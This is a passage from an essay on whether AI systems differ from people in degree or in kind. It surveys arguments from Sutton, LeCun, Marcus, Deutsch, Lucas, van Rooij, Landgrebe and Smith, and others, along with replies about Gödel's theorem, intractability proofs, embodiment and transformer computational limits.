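where *g*ᵢ measures how fast the error grows as that weight increases, and *α*, the step size, is the same for the whole network. A new example therefore moves weights that older skills depend on, and the network loses those skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, Sutton calls it "totally curable". He would give each weight its own step size *α*ᵢ and have the system learn these as well, so that most weights would barely move.

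Networks can also lose the ability to learn new things. In a 2024 Nature paper, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Their remedy was to keep replacing a few little-used artificial neurons with new ones that had random weights. The Decoder reports that Sutton thinks machines need constant renewal of this kind to make discoveries.

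*Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company Sutton founded in July to build a machine that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a brain uses. His co-founder, Khurram Javed, concedes that some products already learn after release. The coding tool Cursor updates the weights of its autocomplete model with batches of data from many users, though it can't teach one person's copy something that only that person needs. Javed also thinks developers could use the new methods for LLMs if they trained a model from scratch. If so, the gap Sutton sees is a difference in kind only in the sense that closing it would take a better way of training networks.

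Sutton's view of LLMs has become a little more favorable. In 2025 he told Patel that language was "a small veneer on the surface" of intelligence. In the Sequoia interview he estimates that language makes up 20 to 25 percent of intelligence, and he calls LLMs an amazing scientific breakthrough.

### Predicting what an action will do

Yann LeCun, who developed a leading type of network for recognising images, thinks that machines need a model of the physical world. He left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which is trying to build one. In a lecture that Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) describes, he defined a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action:

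*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the state at time *t*, *a*ₜ is the action, and *f* is the model. To plan, a machine generates a series of actions, applies *f* to each one in turn, and checks how close the predicted result is to its goal. It evaluates other series the same way and acts only after it finds a good one. LeCun says that almost no current AI agent can predict the outcomes of its actions, and he considers acting without such predictions bad and possibly dangerous.

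LeCun thinks LLMs succeeded because language is unusually easy to predict. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* explains the contrast with video. An LLM can give a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a film. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right. A network trained to minimise the squared error of each pixel will predict the average of the two frames, which shows a faint ball on each side, an outcome that never occurs. LeCun's alternative is to predict an abstract description of the scene, which can leave out unpredictable details.

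He usually cites what machines still can't do. According to Fortune (2026), he told an audience in Davos that there are no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere and in all conditions. A teenager learns to drive in a few hours, but has already spent 16 years watching things move, so the fair comparison is with a machine that has already had long general training. Driverless taxis also carry passengers in several cities, within limits their operators set.

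The more direct reply is that LLMs may have built a model of the world from text. People who write about falling bottles have seen bottles fall, and a network might need to represent how objects behave to predict what those people write. Sutton and LeCun both doubt this, though experiments on networks' internal workings can test it. A coding agent that predicts how a change will affect a program also has a model of that program, even though the program isn't physical. LeCun's claim is most convincing for robots, and it is relevant to human-level intelligence only to the extent that the chosen definition includes dealing with the physical world.

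Sutton agrees that machines need to plan but disagrees about what their models should contain. In a speech reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026), an article on a Chinese science news site, he called it extremely narrow to treat a world model as a simulator of low-level physics. He said a useful model should predict things such as whether you would be happy if you took a certain job. He also told Sequoia that he could think of no machine that had learned a model and then planned with it, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero is one. In 2019 it learned its own model of chess and Go, without being given the rules to plan with, and used it to choose its moves. Javed makes a narrower claim that is harder to refute. He says no machine plans with abstractions it discovered itself, like the private terms athletes invent for parts of a movement.

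LeCun's own systems are neural networks too. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* cites V-JEPA 2 as an example of his approach. The model was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. In May 2025, LeCun said that scaling up LLMs would not lead to human-level AI. He repeated this at a talk in Seoul in October 2026, but also said that LLMs excel at coding and mathematics, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

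### What a child hears and sees

LeCun also argues from quantities of data. 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, reports his figures. A typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, at roughly three bytes each. A child is awake for some 16,000 hours in the first four years and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes. That comes to

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

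which is about as much as all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The comparison looks very different in words. Estimates of how much speech a child hears run from about 2 million to 12 million words a year. The table takes 10 million, extends LeCun's rate of sight to age ten, and counts a token as three-quarters of an English word:

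| | Child by age ten | LLM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 100 million | 15 trillion | LLM has 150,000 times more |
| Data from sight or text | 290 terabytes | 60 terabytes | Child has 5 times more |

At the rate a child hears words, it would take 1.5 million years to hear an LLM's training text. A defender of LLMs can argue that children need so few words because they have already learned a lot by sight about the things people talk about. LeCun uses the amount of data children get from sight to argue that text leaves out most of this knowledge.

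However, bytes are a poor measure of what a child learns, because most of what the eye takes in is nearly the same as a moment before. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but thinks its regularities teach children about gravity and motion. Children born blind are a stronger counterexample. They miss all 290 terabytes and still learn to talk and reason, so human-level intelligence can't require that much data from sight. But they can touch, hear and try things out, so their case doesn't show that text would be enough. LeCun's conclusion also covers only text, and many current models train on images as well.

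Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, take the small number of words children learn from as evidence that they have an inborn system for language that LLMs lack. They also contrast the brain's power use, about 20 watts, with the 70 megawatts needed by one cluster of 100,000 AI chips. At those rates, the cluster uses as much energy in 90 seconds as a brain does in ten years. The brain is far more efficient by this measure, but an inefficient learner might end up just as capable.

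### Learning new skills from few examples

ARC Prize defines intelligence by learning efficiency, an idea that comes from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which also takes into account a system's built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. Learning efficiency can affect how capable a machine becomes, as well as how it gets there, because people's work includes learning things for which little data exists.

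A simple formula makes this clear. Suppose that skill after *n* examples is

*S*(*n*) = 1 − e^(−*n*/*τ*)

where 1 is perfect performance and a larger *τ* means slower learning. With an invented *τ* of 100 for a fast learner and 10,000 for a slow one, the results are:

| Examples available | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 10% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

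The two learners would be indistinguishable after 100,000 examples, but the slow one is useless when only 50 are available, as in the first week of an unusual job or the study of a rare disease.

The 150,000-fold gap in words describes only an LLM's first training, though. Once trained, an LLM can often learn a task from a few examples in its instructions, just as an adult learns a card game faster than a baby. But Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reviews comparisons of LLMs with people and finds that they mostly learn and generalise less efficiently than people on reasoning tasks. Some of those comparisons used models that are now old.

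Chollet has changed his mind more than the other critics. For years he held that LLMs mainly retrieve memorised patterns and can't adapt to anything new. In December 2024, after OpenAI's o3 did well on his puzzles, he wrote that it could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models could not. In 2025 he shortened his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five. He still thought something had to be added, and co-founded a company, Ndea, to combine neural networks with a search for short programs that fit a task's examples.

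### Rules that apply to anything

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks struggle to learn rules that hold for every case. In an experiment published in 1998, he trained a network to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it 1111, it answered 1110. People shown the same examples usually conclude that the output always matches the input. In Marcus's network, each output digit had its own weights, and the weights for the last digit had only been trained to produce 0, so training on more even numbers would have made the mistake more certain.

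The transformers used in LLMs apply the same weights at every position in a text, so they can often use what they learned at one position at another. This removes the specific cause of the failure in 1998, but doesn't guarantee that training will find an exact rule. Marcus thinks developers should build in symbols and operations on them, like those in ordinary computer programs. In July 2025 he argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated this approach, because they did better when they could write and run code. If so, developers have already started to supply what he said was missing. People also use pencil and paper for long sums, so the model's need for a separate tool is not an objection.

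Bolhuis and colleagues similarly claim that the human mind builds sentences recursively, by putting phrases inside phrases, while LLMs only analyse strings of words. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", for example, "holds" has to agree with "man" even though "cabinet" is nearer. Lappin describes an experiment in which GPT-2 and similar models did worse than chance on sentences of this type. But the failure came partly from how researchers tested the models. Andrew Lampinen noticed that people in such experiments had received instructions and the models had not. When he gave the larger of two language models just two example sentences, it beat people on almost every such construction.

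Bolhuis and colleagues also object that LLMs can learn "impossible" languages, with rules that no human language uses. They cite a study in which models did as well with backwards scientific text as with normal text. Other researchers found that models learned English better than impossible variants of it, and the two sides disagree about whether the variants were a fair test. Even if Bolhuis and colleagues are right, the result doesn't show that LLMs lack a capacity, because it would mean they can learn languages that people can't. It is better evidence that LLMs learn language differently from children.

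### Creating new explanations

The British physicist David Deutsch thinks that people can create new explanations, which no present machine can do. Ancient astronomers could predict eclipses from past records without knowing why eclipses happen. According to Deutsch, no amount of such data contains the explanation, so somebody has to guess it and then look for faults in the guess. He argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that nobody will be able to program this ability until philosophers and scientists understand how it works. Deutsch also thinks that conversation alone can't show that a machine has this ability, because an examiner must be able to explain where the machine's ideas came from.

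Evolution is an obvious counterexample to the claim about programming, since it involves no understanding, yet it produced people who can create explanations. Training also finds procedures that no engineer understands, so it might find one for creating explanations. Deutsch can reply that evolution took billions of years, and that nobody has shown that predicting text leads to the same ability. But that reply leaves open whether enlarging networks would produce the ability.

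In Berlin in September 2025, Sam Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that a future GPT model had worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could describe which problems it had considered and why. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him. Fortune reports a similar standard from Davos, that an AI on a par with humans must come up with its own breakthrough conjectures, which is much harder than proving other people's. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't meet that standard, because people had posed the question, although such a difficult proof may well require new ideas.

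Some researchers at AI companies see the same weakness. In a 2026 talk summarised in Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), Roberta Raileanu of Google DeepMind said that AI agents can propose a hypothesis, run an experiment and improve on the best known result, but do not reliably make conceptual leaps. Over long projects, they stop improving where human researchers continue. This is a finding about reliability, and most scientists don't reliably make conceptual leaps either. If the standard is an average adult, a machine could reach human level without passing Deutsch's test.

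### The same dispute about animals

Biologists and psychologists have long had a similar argument about humans and other animals. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, however great, "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". Sutton agrees, and told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

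Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in *Darwin's mistake* (2008) that only humans reason about relations between relations, though they accepted that humans evolved from other animals. An example of such reasoning is seeing that two different pairs are alike because each consists of matching things. Animals that seem to do this may be using a simpler method. Pigeons trained to tell displays of 16 identical pictures from displays of 16 different ones did well until the displays became small, and then often treated two different pictures as the same.

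Entropy, a measure of variety, explains why. When *n* pictures are all different, the entropy is log₂ *n* bits, and when they are all the same it is 0. Sixteen different pictures have an entropy of 4 bits, but two different pictures have only 1, which is closer to 0 than to 4. A bird that judged by variety would therefore make this mistake, while one that understood "same" and "different" would not. Later experiments give Darwin's view more support. In 2016 Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik reported that most newly hatched ducklings first shown two matching objects preferred to follow a new matching pair. Penn and his co-authors could answer that a pair is too simple a case to show reasoning about relations between relations.

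The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, roughly the number expected in a primate brain of its size. In that respect, it is an ordinary primate brain scaled up. If Penn and his co-authors are also right, more of the same tissue may have helped to produce an ability that smaller brains lack entirely. That would be a superficial difference in kind in Adler's sense. Larger artificial networks might likewise gain a capacity that today's networks lack.

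But human brains may differ from those of other apes in ways that a neuron count doesn't show, such as how the neurons connect. Having more neurons also isn't enough for human intelligence. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. Its cerebral cortex has about 5.6 billion, compared with 16 billion in ours.

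## Arguments that no computer, or no trained network, could reach human level

Sutton, LeCun and Marcus think engineers could add whatever present machines lack. A few philosophers, physicists and cognitive scientists argue from theory that nothing engineers add will ever let a machine match what people do. Some of their arguments cover every computer, and others cover only machines that learn from data. Searle's Chinese room argument is not one of them, because Searle allowed that the room's answers could be as good as a native speaker's.

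### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

A formal system is a set of axioms with exact rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal system that can do basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statement. He gave each formula and each proof a code number, which turned statements about what the system can prove into statements about numbers. This let him build a sentence, *G*, that amounts to "this system cannot prove *G*".

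Suppose the system proved *G*. It could then also prove that *G* is provable, which is the negation of *G*. A consistent system can't prove both, so it doesn't prove *G*. That is what *G* states, so *G* is true.

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas used this result to argue that minds are essentially different from machines. *Minds, machines and Gödel* (Lucas, 1961) holds that every machine is in essence "a concrete instantiation of a formal system". Any consistent machine that can do arithmetic therefore has a sentence *G* that it cannot produce as true, whereas we can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that it is true. If Lucas is right, nobody could build a machine with all human cognitive abilities, even in principle, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published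 in 1989 and 1994, and suggested that brains use quantum processes that no computer can reproduce.

The argument depends on the claim that we can see that *G* is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *G* is true if the system is consistent, and the system itself can prove this conditional statement. A person does better than the machine only by knowing that the machine is consistent. Gödel's second theorem says that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So if a human mind were such a system, it would have a *G* of its own that it could not prove, and the argument does not rule this out.

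Even leading logicians can be wrong about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he thought were true, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 showing that they led to a contradiction. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are slips, which they correct when they notice them. But Lucas would still need to know that the corrected beliefs are consistent, and before Russell's letter Frege would have said that his axioms were consistent.

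C. H. Whiteley called Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" in a reply, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962). Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, and Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but nobody would conclude that he has a lesser kind of mind.

The argument also fits LLMs poorly. An LLM runs on a chip that follows exact rules, but the sentences it writes are not theorems derived from consistent axioms. LLMs sometimes contradict themselves, and Gödel's theorem does not limit what an inconsistent source can assert. Turing made this point in a 1947 lecture. He said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", but that the theorems put no such limit on a machine that may make mistakes.

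### A proof about learning from human behaviour

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thought could be a form of computation, which Lucas denied. They argue that building a human-level machine by learning is possible in principle but infeasible in practice. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any present or future learning method.

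Each situation *s* is a string of *n* bits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the smaller set that people might show in situation *s*. Ingenia can draw examples of situations and behaviours from a source *D*, and has to find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed limit, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing, and *ε*(*n*) is a small margin that may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some power of 1/*n*. If people might show 4 of 16 possible behaviours, guessing succeeds 25 percent of the time, and a program that always managed 26 percent would pass. Ingenia's method is also allowed to fail on most attempts.

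Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no tractable method can do this. A method is tractable if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some power of *n*, such as *n*³. The alternative is usually growth like 2ⁿ:

| *n* | *n*³ | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 125,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 1 million | about 10³⁰ |
| 300 | 27 million | about 10⁹⁰ |

A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would get through 2¹⁰⁰ steps in about 40,000 years.

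The proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast method for one problem would also solve another, here called Perfect-vs-Chance, that is thought to have no fast method. In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone supplies examples that each pair a string *x* with a single bit *y*, and promises that either a short, fast program predicts *y* from *x* every time, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which is true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most experts believe that some of those problems have no fast method, though nobody has proved it.

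Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with *x* as the situation and *y* as the behaviour, run it several times and test the best resulting program on new examples. The method would almost certainly find a program that beats chance if a perfect program exists, but no program it finds would beat chance if there is no perfect one. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so if there is no fast way to do that, Ingenia has no such method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is at best a "decoy" that fails to capture human behaviour even approximately.

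In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) identifies the gap in the proof. *D* begins as a source of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any source that a fast program could imitate. The reduction depends on this, because the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance have nothing to do with people. The theorem therefore rules out only a method that learns from every such source. Some of these sources are unlearnable, such as one that scrambles each situation with a cryptographic function, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is one of them.

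Guerzhoy shows that if the proof worked, it would also work with "labels for photographs" in place of "human behaviour". It would then prove that no machine can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection on which networks have done well since 2012. The same steps would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey.

The mistake is to apply a worst-case result to a particular case. An NP-hard problem is hard in its worst cases, but many other cases may be easy. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives an example from neural networks. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden neurons and one output can fit a given set of examples. Engineers still train networks with billions of weights, because they don't need a method that works on every possible set of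 examples. According to the Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), AI and other advances have already brought most of the practical benefits of a fast method for all NP-complete problems, while secret codes remain unbroken.

Supporters of the proof might try to repair it by pointing out that people with pencil and paper can carry out any algorithm, including a cryptographic one, so human behaviour contains unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps written on the paper. If the data leave them out, the task becomes unnatural, like predicting someone's coded messages without seeing the key. A machine that can run programs doesn't need to learn an algorithm's outputs from examples anyway.

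There is also evidence against van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion that existing systems fail even the theorem's low standard, both for the whole mind and for single capacities such as language. An LLM with a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of text correctly predicts a human writer's next piece thousands of times as often as blind guessing would. Van Rooij and colleagues expect more critical tests to expose differences from people, and such tests often do, but a system can fail a demanding test and still do much better than chance.

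Children are another difficulty for the proof, since each of them learns to behave like a human being from a limited sample of other people's behavior. The obvious explanation is that evolution gave them brains suited to the task. Guerzhoy similarly argues that every machine learning method has inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies that make some patterns easier to learn than others. Image networks, for example, check every part of a picture for the same small patterns, which helps because a cat may be anywhere in it. Nobody knows whether a good enough set of biases for human-level intelligence exists, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning it is feasible. But a proof that it is infeasible has to account for inductive biases, which this proof does not do.

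### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that mathematics itself stands in the way. The computer scientist William Rapaport works at the same university as Smith. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) sets out their argument, which in essence is this:

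1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
2. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do.
3. The brain is a complex system, and nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. Human-level machine intelligence is therefore impossible.

They define a complex system as one whose behaviour depends on much more of its past than the last step or two, and which can't be averaged over without losing essential information. They say that even an approximate model of such a system must fail, because its results diverge from reality exponentially. For example, if a model of a brain starts with an error of one part in a million and the error doubles every second, then after 20 seconds the error is about a million (2²⁰) times larger and the model no longer predicts anything.

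Rapaport objects that "nobody can" could mean either that nobody now knows how to model complex systems or that no mathematics for modelling them could exist. The conclusion requires the second meaning, but the evidence supports only the first. Landgrebe and Smith compare their claim to Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, whereas Landgrebe and Smith examine methods that have failed and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. They also concede that mathematicians will discover new types of model. One book they rely on for their account of complex systems states that such systems can be understood and are "algorithmic".

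Rapaport is right about this, but the first premise is weaker still. A human-level machine has to fall within the range of human ability, which doesn't require predicting any particular person's brain. Errors also grow in weather models, and their forecasts are of little use beyond about two weeks, but their output for the third week still looks like weather, with plausible storms in plausible places. Similarly, a simulated brain that diverged from the original after 20 seconds might go on thinking, though its thoughts would differ from the original's.

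Landgrebe and Smith expect far more of a machine than people achieve. They ask that self-driving cars have the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides, which no human driver has. Rapaport argues that a mind must work from an incomplete model of the world, because a mind that took in every detail would be too overwhelmed to act. If people manage with incomplete models, a machine might too.

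Landgrebe and Smith wrote that it was impossible even to begin collecting the data for training a network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. LLMs now converse at length on almost any subject without a mathematical theory of conversation. They still go wrong, sometimes badly, so they don't refute the claim that no network could converse perfectly, but they show that the lack of a theory was much less of an obstacle than Landgrebe and Smith supposed.

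### Whether intelligence needs a living body

Landgrebe and Smith also observe that machines do not consist of living cells and cannot keep themselves alive or reproduce. The philosopher Evan Thompson gave life a more fundamental role in *Mind in Life* (2007), which draws on his work with the biologist Francisco Varela. A living cell constantly rebuilds itself out of what it takes in and dies if it stops, so some things are good or bad for it. Sugar, for example, is food only because organisms such as bacteria can live on it. On Thompson's view, minds developed from this basic concern with staying alive. A computer does not make its own parts or need anything to keep existing, so nothing matters to it.

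This may be a good account of where minds came from, but it rules out human-level machines only if it also shows that nothing without a living body could do the cognitive tasks that living things do.

In the 1990s, Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues ran experiments that show both the appeal of the argument and the difficulty with this step. They asked people to draw cards from four decks. Every ten cards from either of two bad decks paid $1,000 but cost $1,250 in penalties, a net loss of $250. Every ten cards from either of the two good decks paid $500 and cost $250, a net gain of $250. Healthy people began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, even before they could say what was wrong with it, and they moved to the good ones. Patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes had normal intelligence scores but didn't show this reaction, and they kept choosing the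 bad decks.

Bodily reactions therefore seem to help people make decisions. But a program of a few lines, with no body, would also soon choose the good decks if it tried every deck and kept a running average of the results. The experiment supports a claim about how human brains decide, but does not show whether a machine could decide well by other means.

Defenders of the living-body argument can reply that the program only simulates a decision, just as, in Searle's example, a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Rapaport thinks this depends on what is simulated, because a simulated storm is not a storm but a simulated addition does produce the sum. He groups thinking with addition, since both work on information. Thompson would deny that thinking is only work on information, and the dispute matters a great deal if the question is whether a machine cares about anything or understands what it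 says. If "human-level" refers to the tasks a machine can do, Thompson's side needs to name a task that requires metabolism. The best candidate is probably deciding what is worth doing without instructions.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would not cover every artificial system. Landgrebe and Smith say that machines, as people generally understand the word, are lifeless. Rapaport replies that this is about as true as "birds fly", since many birds don't, and that even Searle called our bodies and brains machines. If engineers built something that grew and fed itself, a theory that ties intelligence to life would give no reason to deny that it could think.

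### What a transformer can compute

Some limits on machines are proven. An *n*-gram model, an older type of text predictor, chooses the next word by counting what followed the last few words in its training text. However much text it is trained on, it cannot add arbitrarily long numbers, because the digits it needs may lie further back than the few words it uses. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) reads the phrase "stochastic parrots" as a claim that LLMs are like *n*-gram models. The comparison fails here because a transformer can use all the text it is given.

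Transformers have a different limit, which is the number of successive steps they can use to compute one word. The chip can work on every position in the text at once within a layer, but each layer has to wait for the one before it. A model with 100 layers therefore has a fixed number of steps per word, however long the problem is. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ if it answers immediately. Circuits of a fixed depth can solve these problems using gates that count how many of their inputs are on.

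A shell game shows what this excludes. Someone hides a ball under one of five cups and gives the model a list of swaps, and the model has to say immediately where the ball ends up. If TC⁰ is as limited as most theorists believe, no transformer can do this for lists of every length. (With four cups it could, for reasons to do with the algebra of rearrangements.)

The limit is mild for lists of swaps, because a network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Twenty rounds are enough for 2²⁰ swaps, or about a million, so a model with enough layers for twenty rounds could handle any list a person would type. Other problems seem to have no such shortcut. To find the output of a long chain of logic gates, for example, a network may have to work through the gates one by one, and then it runs out of layers much sooner.

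Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit. In the shell game, the model can write down the order of the cups after the first swap, read it back, write down the order after the second, and continue to the end of the list. Each step is easy, and the model can take more steps when the list is longer. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that if the number of written steps can grow as any fixed power of the problem's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

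People have a similar limit. The computer scientist Jerome Feldman pointed out in the 1980s that a brain cell takes several milliseconds to respond, so whatever someone does in half a second can involve only about a hundred successive steps. People also write things down when a problem takes more steps than they can manage in their heads.

Like the universal approximation theorem, these results leave open whether training would find suitable weights. Guerzhoy sorted well-known sceptical arguments by the limit they imply and found that a surprising number were about this question of training. LeCun's case for world models is an example, because a large enough network could represent such a model but might not be able to learn one from a realistic amount of text. No existing theorem settles whether it can, so researchers have to test networks and examine their insides.

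### What a valid proof would have to assume about people

An impossibility proof compares machines with people, so it needs premises about people as exact as those about machines. The premises about people are the weakest part of the proofs so far. Lucas assumed that people can recognise their own consistency, and van Rooij and colleagues needed a mathematical description of human behaviour that nobody has.

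A successful proof would have to define human level precisely enough for mathematics, and in a way that real people satisfy. A definition that required solving every case of an NP-hard problem would exclude people too. The proof would also have to allow people and machines the same aids. Comparing a person who has pencil and paper with a transformer that must answer immediately would prove little.

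To rule out every computer, the proof would also have to assume that brains do something no computer can even approximate. Penrose accepted this, which is why he looked for new physics in the brain. Physicists can in principle simulate the processes they know of as closely as they like, and nobody has found an exception in brain cells. A proof that rules out only trained networks can assume less about brains, but as Guerzhoy says, it has to describe the training data and the biases of the learning method.

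Finally, the proof has to be compatible with the fact that people exist. Guerzhoy argues that if physical processes produced human intelligence and yet no such process can do so tractably, then either the usual belief about NP-hard problems is wrong or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds the first easier to believe. A third possibility is that evolution used far more time and trials than any engineer could. Human-level machines would then take enormous resources to build, but they would not be impossible, and engineers would need those resources only if they had to repeat evolution's search from the beginning.

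Guerzhoy expects that if a human-level language system ever appears, someone will demonstrate it before anyone formally proves that it is human-level, or even that such a system is possible. By contrast, the theory of the chain reaction came before anyone observed one.

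## The case that human level is not a point on a single scale

Anyone who asks whether machines fall short of people only in degree assumes that both sit on one scale. Some philosophers deny that such a scale exists. If they are right, a machine can be far ahead of people in some ways and far behind in others, and there may be no fact about whether it is above or below human level overall.

### Strange intelligence

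In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against what they call the linear model, which ranks every intelligent being on a line from less to more intelligent. The model places chess programs low on this line despite their skill, people higher, and superintelligence at the top.

They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter did, as the ability to use information to achieve goals in a range of environments. But the possible goals and environments are countless, and they see no non-arbitrary way to list and weight them. If one formula gave a system an intelligence of 3.56, there would always be another, about as plausible, that gave a very different number. Humans are not a natural standard either, since they can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

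Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar insofar as it resembles ours in what it does or how it works. They expect AI to be strange intelligence, which combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. A strange intelligence passes people in different abilities at different times, so there may be no right answer to which model first reached human level. The question would have an answer if intelligence were a single scale, because a machine that went from below people to above them would have to pass the human point.

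If AI is strange, a bizarre mistake does not by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence. Researchers can make a network mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly by altering the image too slightly for people to notice. Critics took such errors as proof that the networks had never learned the concepts. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures of, say, dogs until a network labelled them as cats, then trained a new network on those pictures with the label "cat". The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network recognised ordinary photographs of cats far better than chance. The alterations therefore contained information about cats that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the networks' errors to optical illusions, which do not show that humans lack general intelligence.

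For the same reason, one high score does not prove general ability. A language model may do well on an IQ test and still lack the abilities that usually go with a high score in people.

Their advice about failures is sound for isolated errors. So if Walsh is right that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that GPT-6 Astra cannot, this alone would not refute Brockman. But a system that fails a whole class of tasks, however examiners phrase them, lacks an ability. How much that matters depends on the definition of human level.

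The argument about Model X and Model Y is weaker for comparisons among people. Psychologists since Charles Spearman in 1904 have found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, although Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner for the view that people's intellectual skills correlate poorly. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites research in which the general scores from different sets of tests correlated above 0.95. Model X and Model Y would therefore rank people in almost the same order. The choice of model matters when one candidate is stronger in some abilities and weaker in others, as often happens when examiners compare a person with a machine.

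The philosopher P. D. Magnus raises a related objection to the question that Chen and colleagues' comment in Nature takes as its title, "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?" In *Turing cycles*, a blog post from February 2026, Magnus calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities" and answers that machines may have it in one sense and lack it in another. Chen and colleagues could accept much of this, since they required breadth and depth rather than a position on a single scale. But applying their definition still requires deciding which tasks a machine may fail.

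### Degrees of a single ability

Even without one overall scale, machines might differ from people in degree in each separate ability. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, argue that cognitive abilities lie on a continuum. They think many sceptics wrongly assume that a machine either has an ability at the human level or doesn't have it at all.

One example is theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. In the story used in a standard test, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what that person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 passed such tests, but when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent in a 2023 version, the model still answered as if the person believed the label. Ullman concluded that such models probably had no theory of mind.

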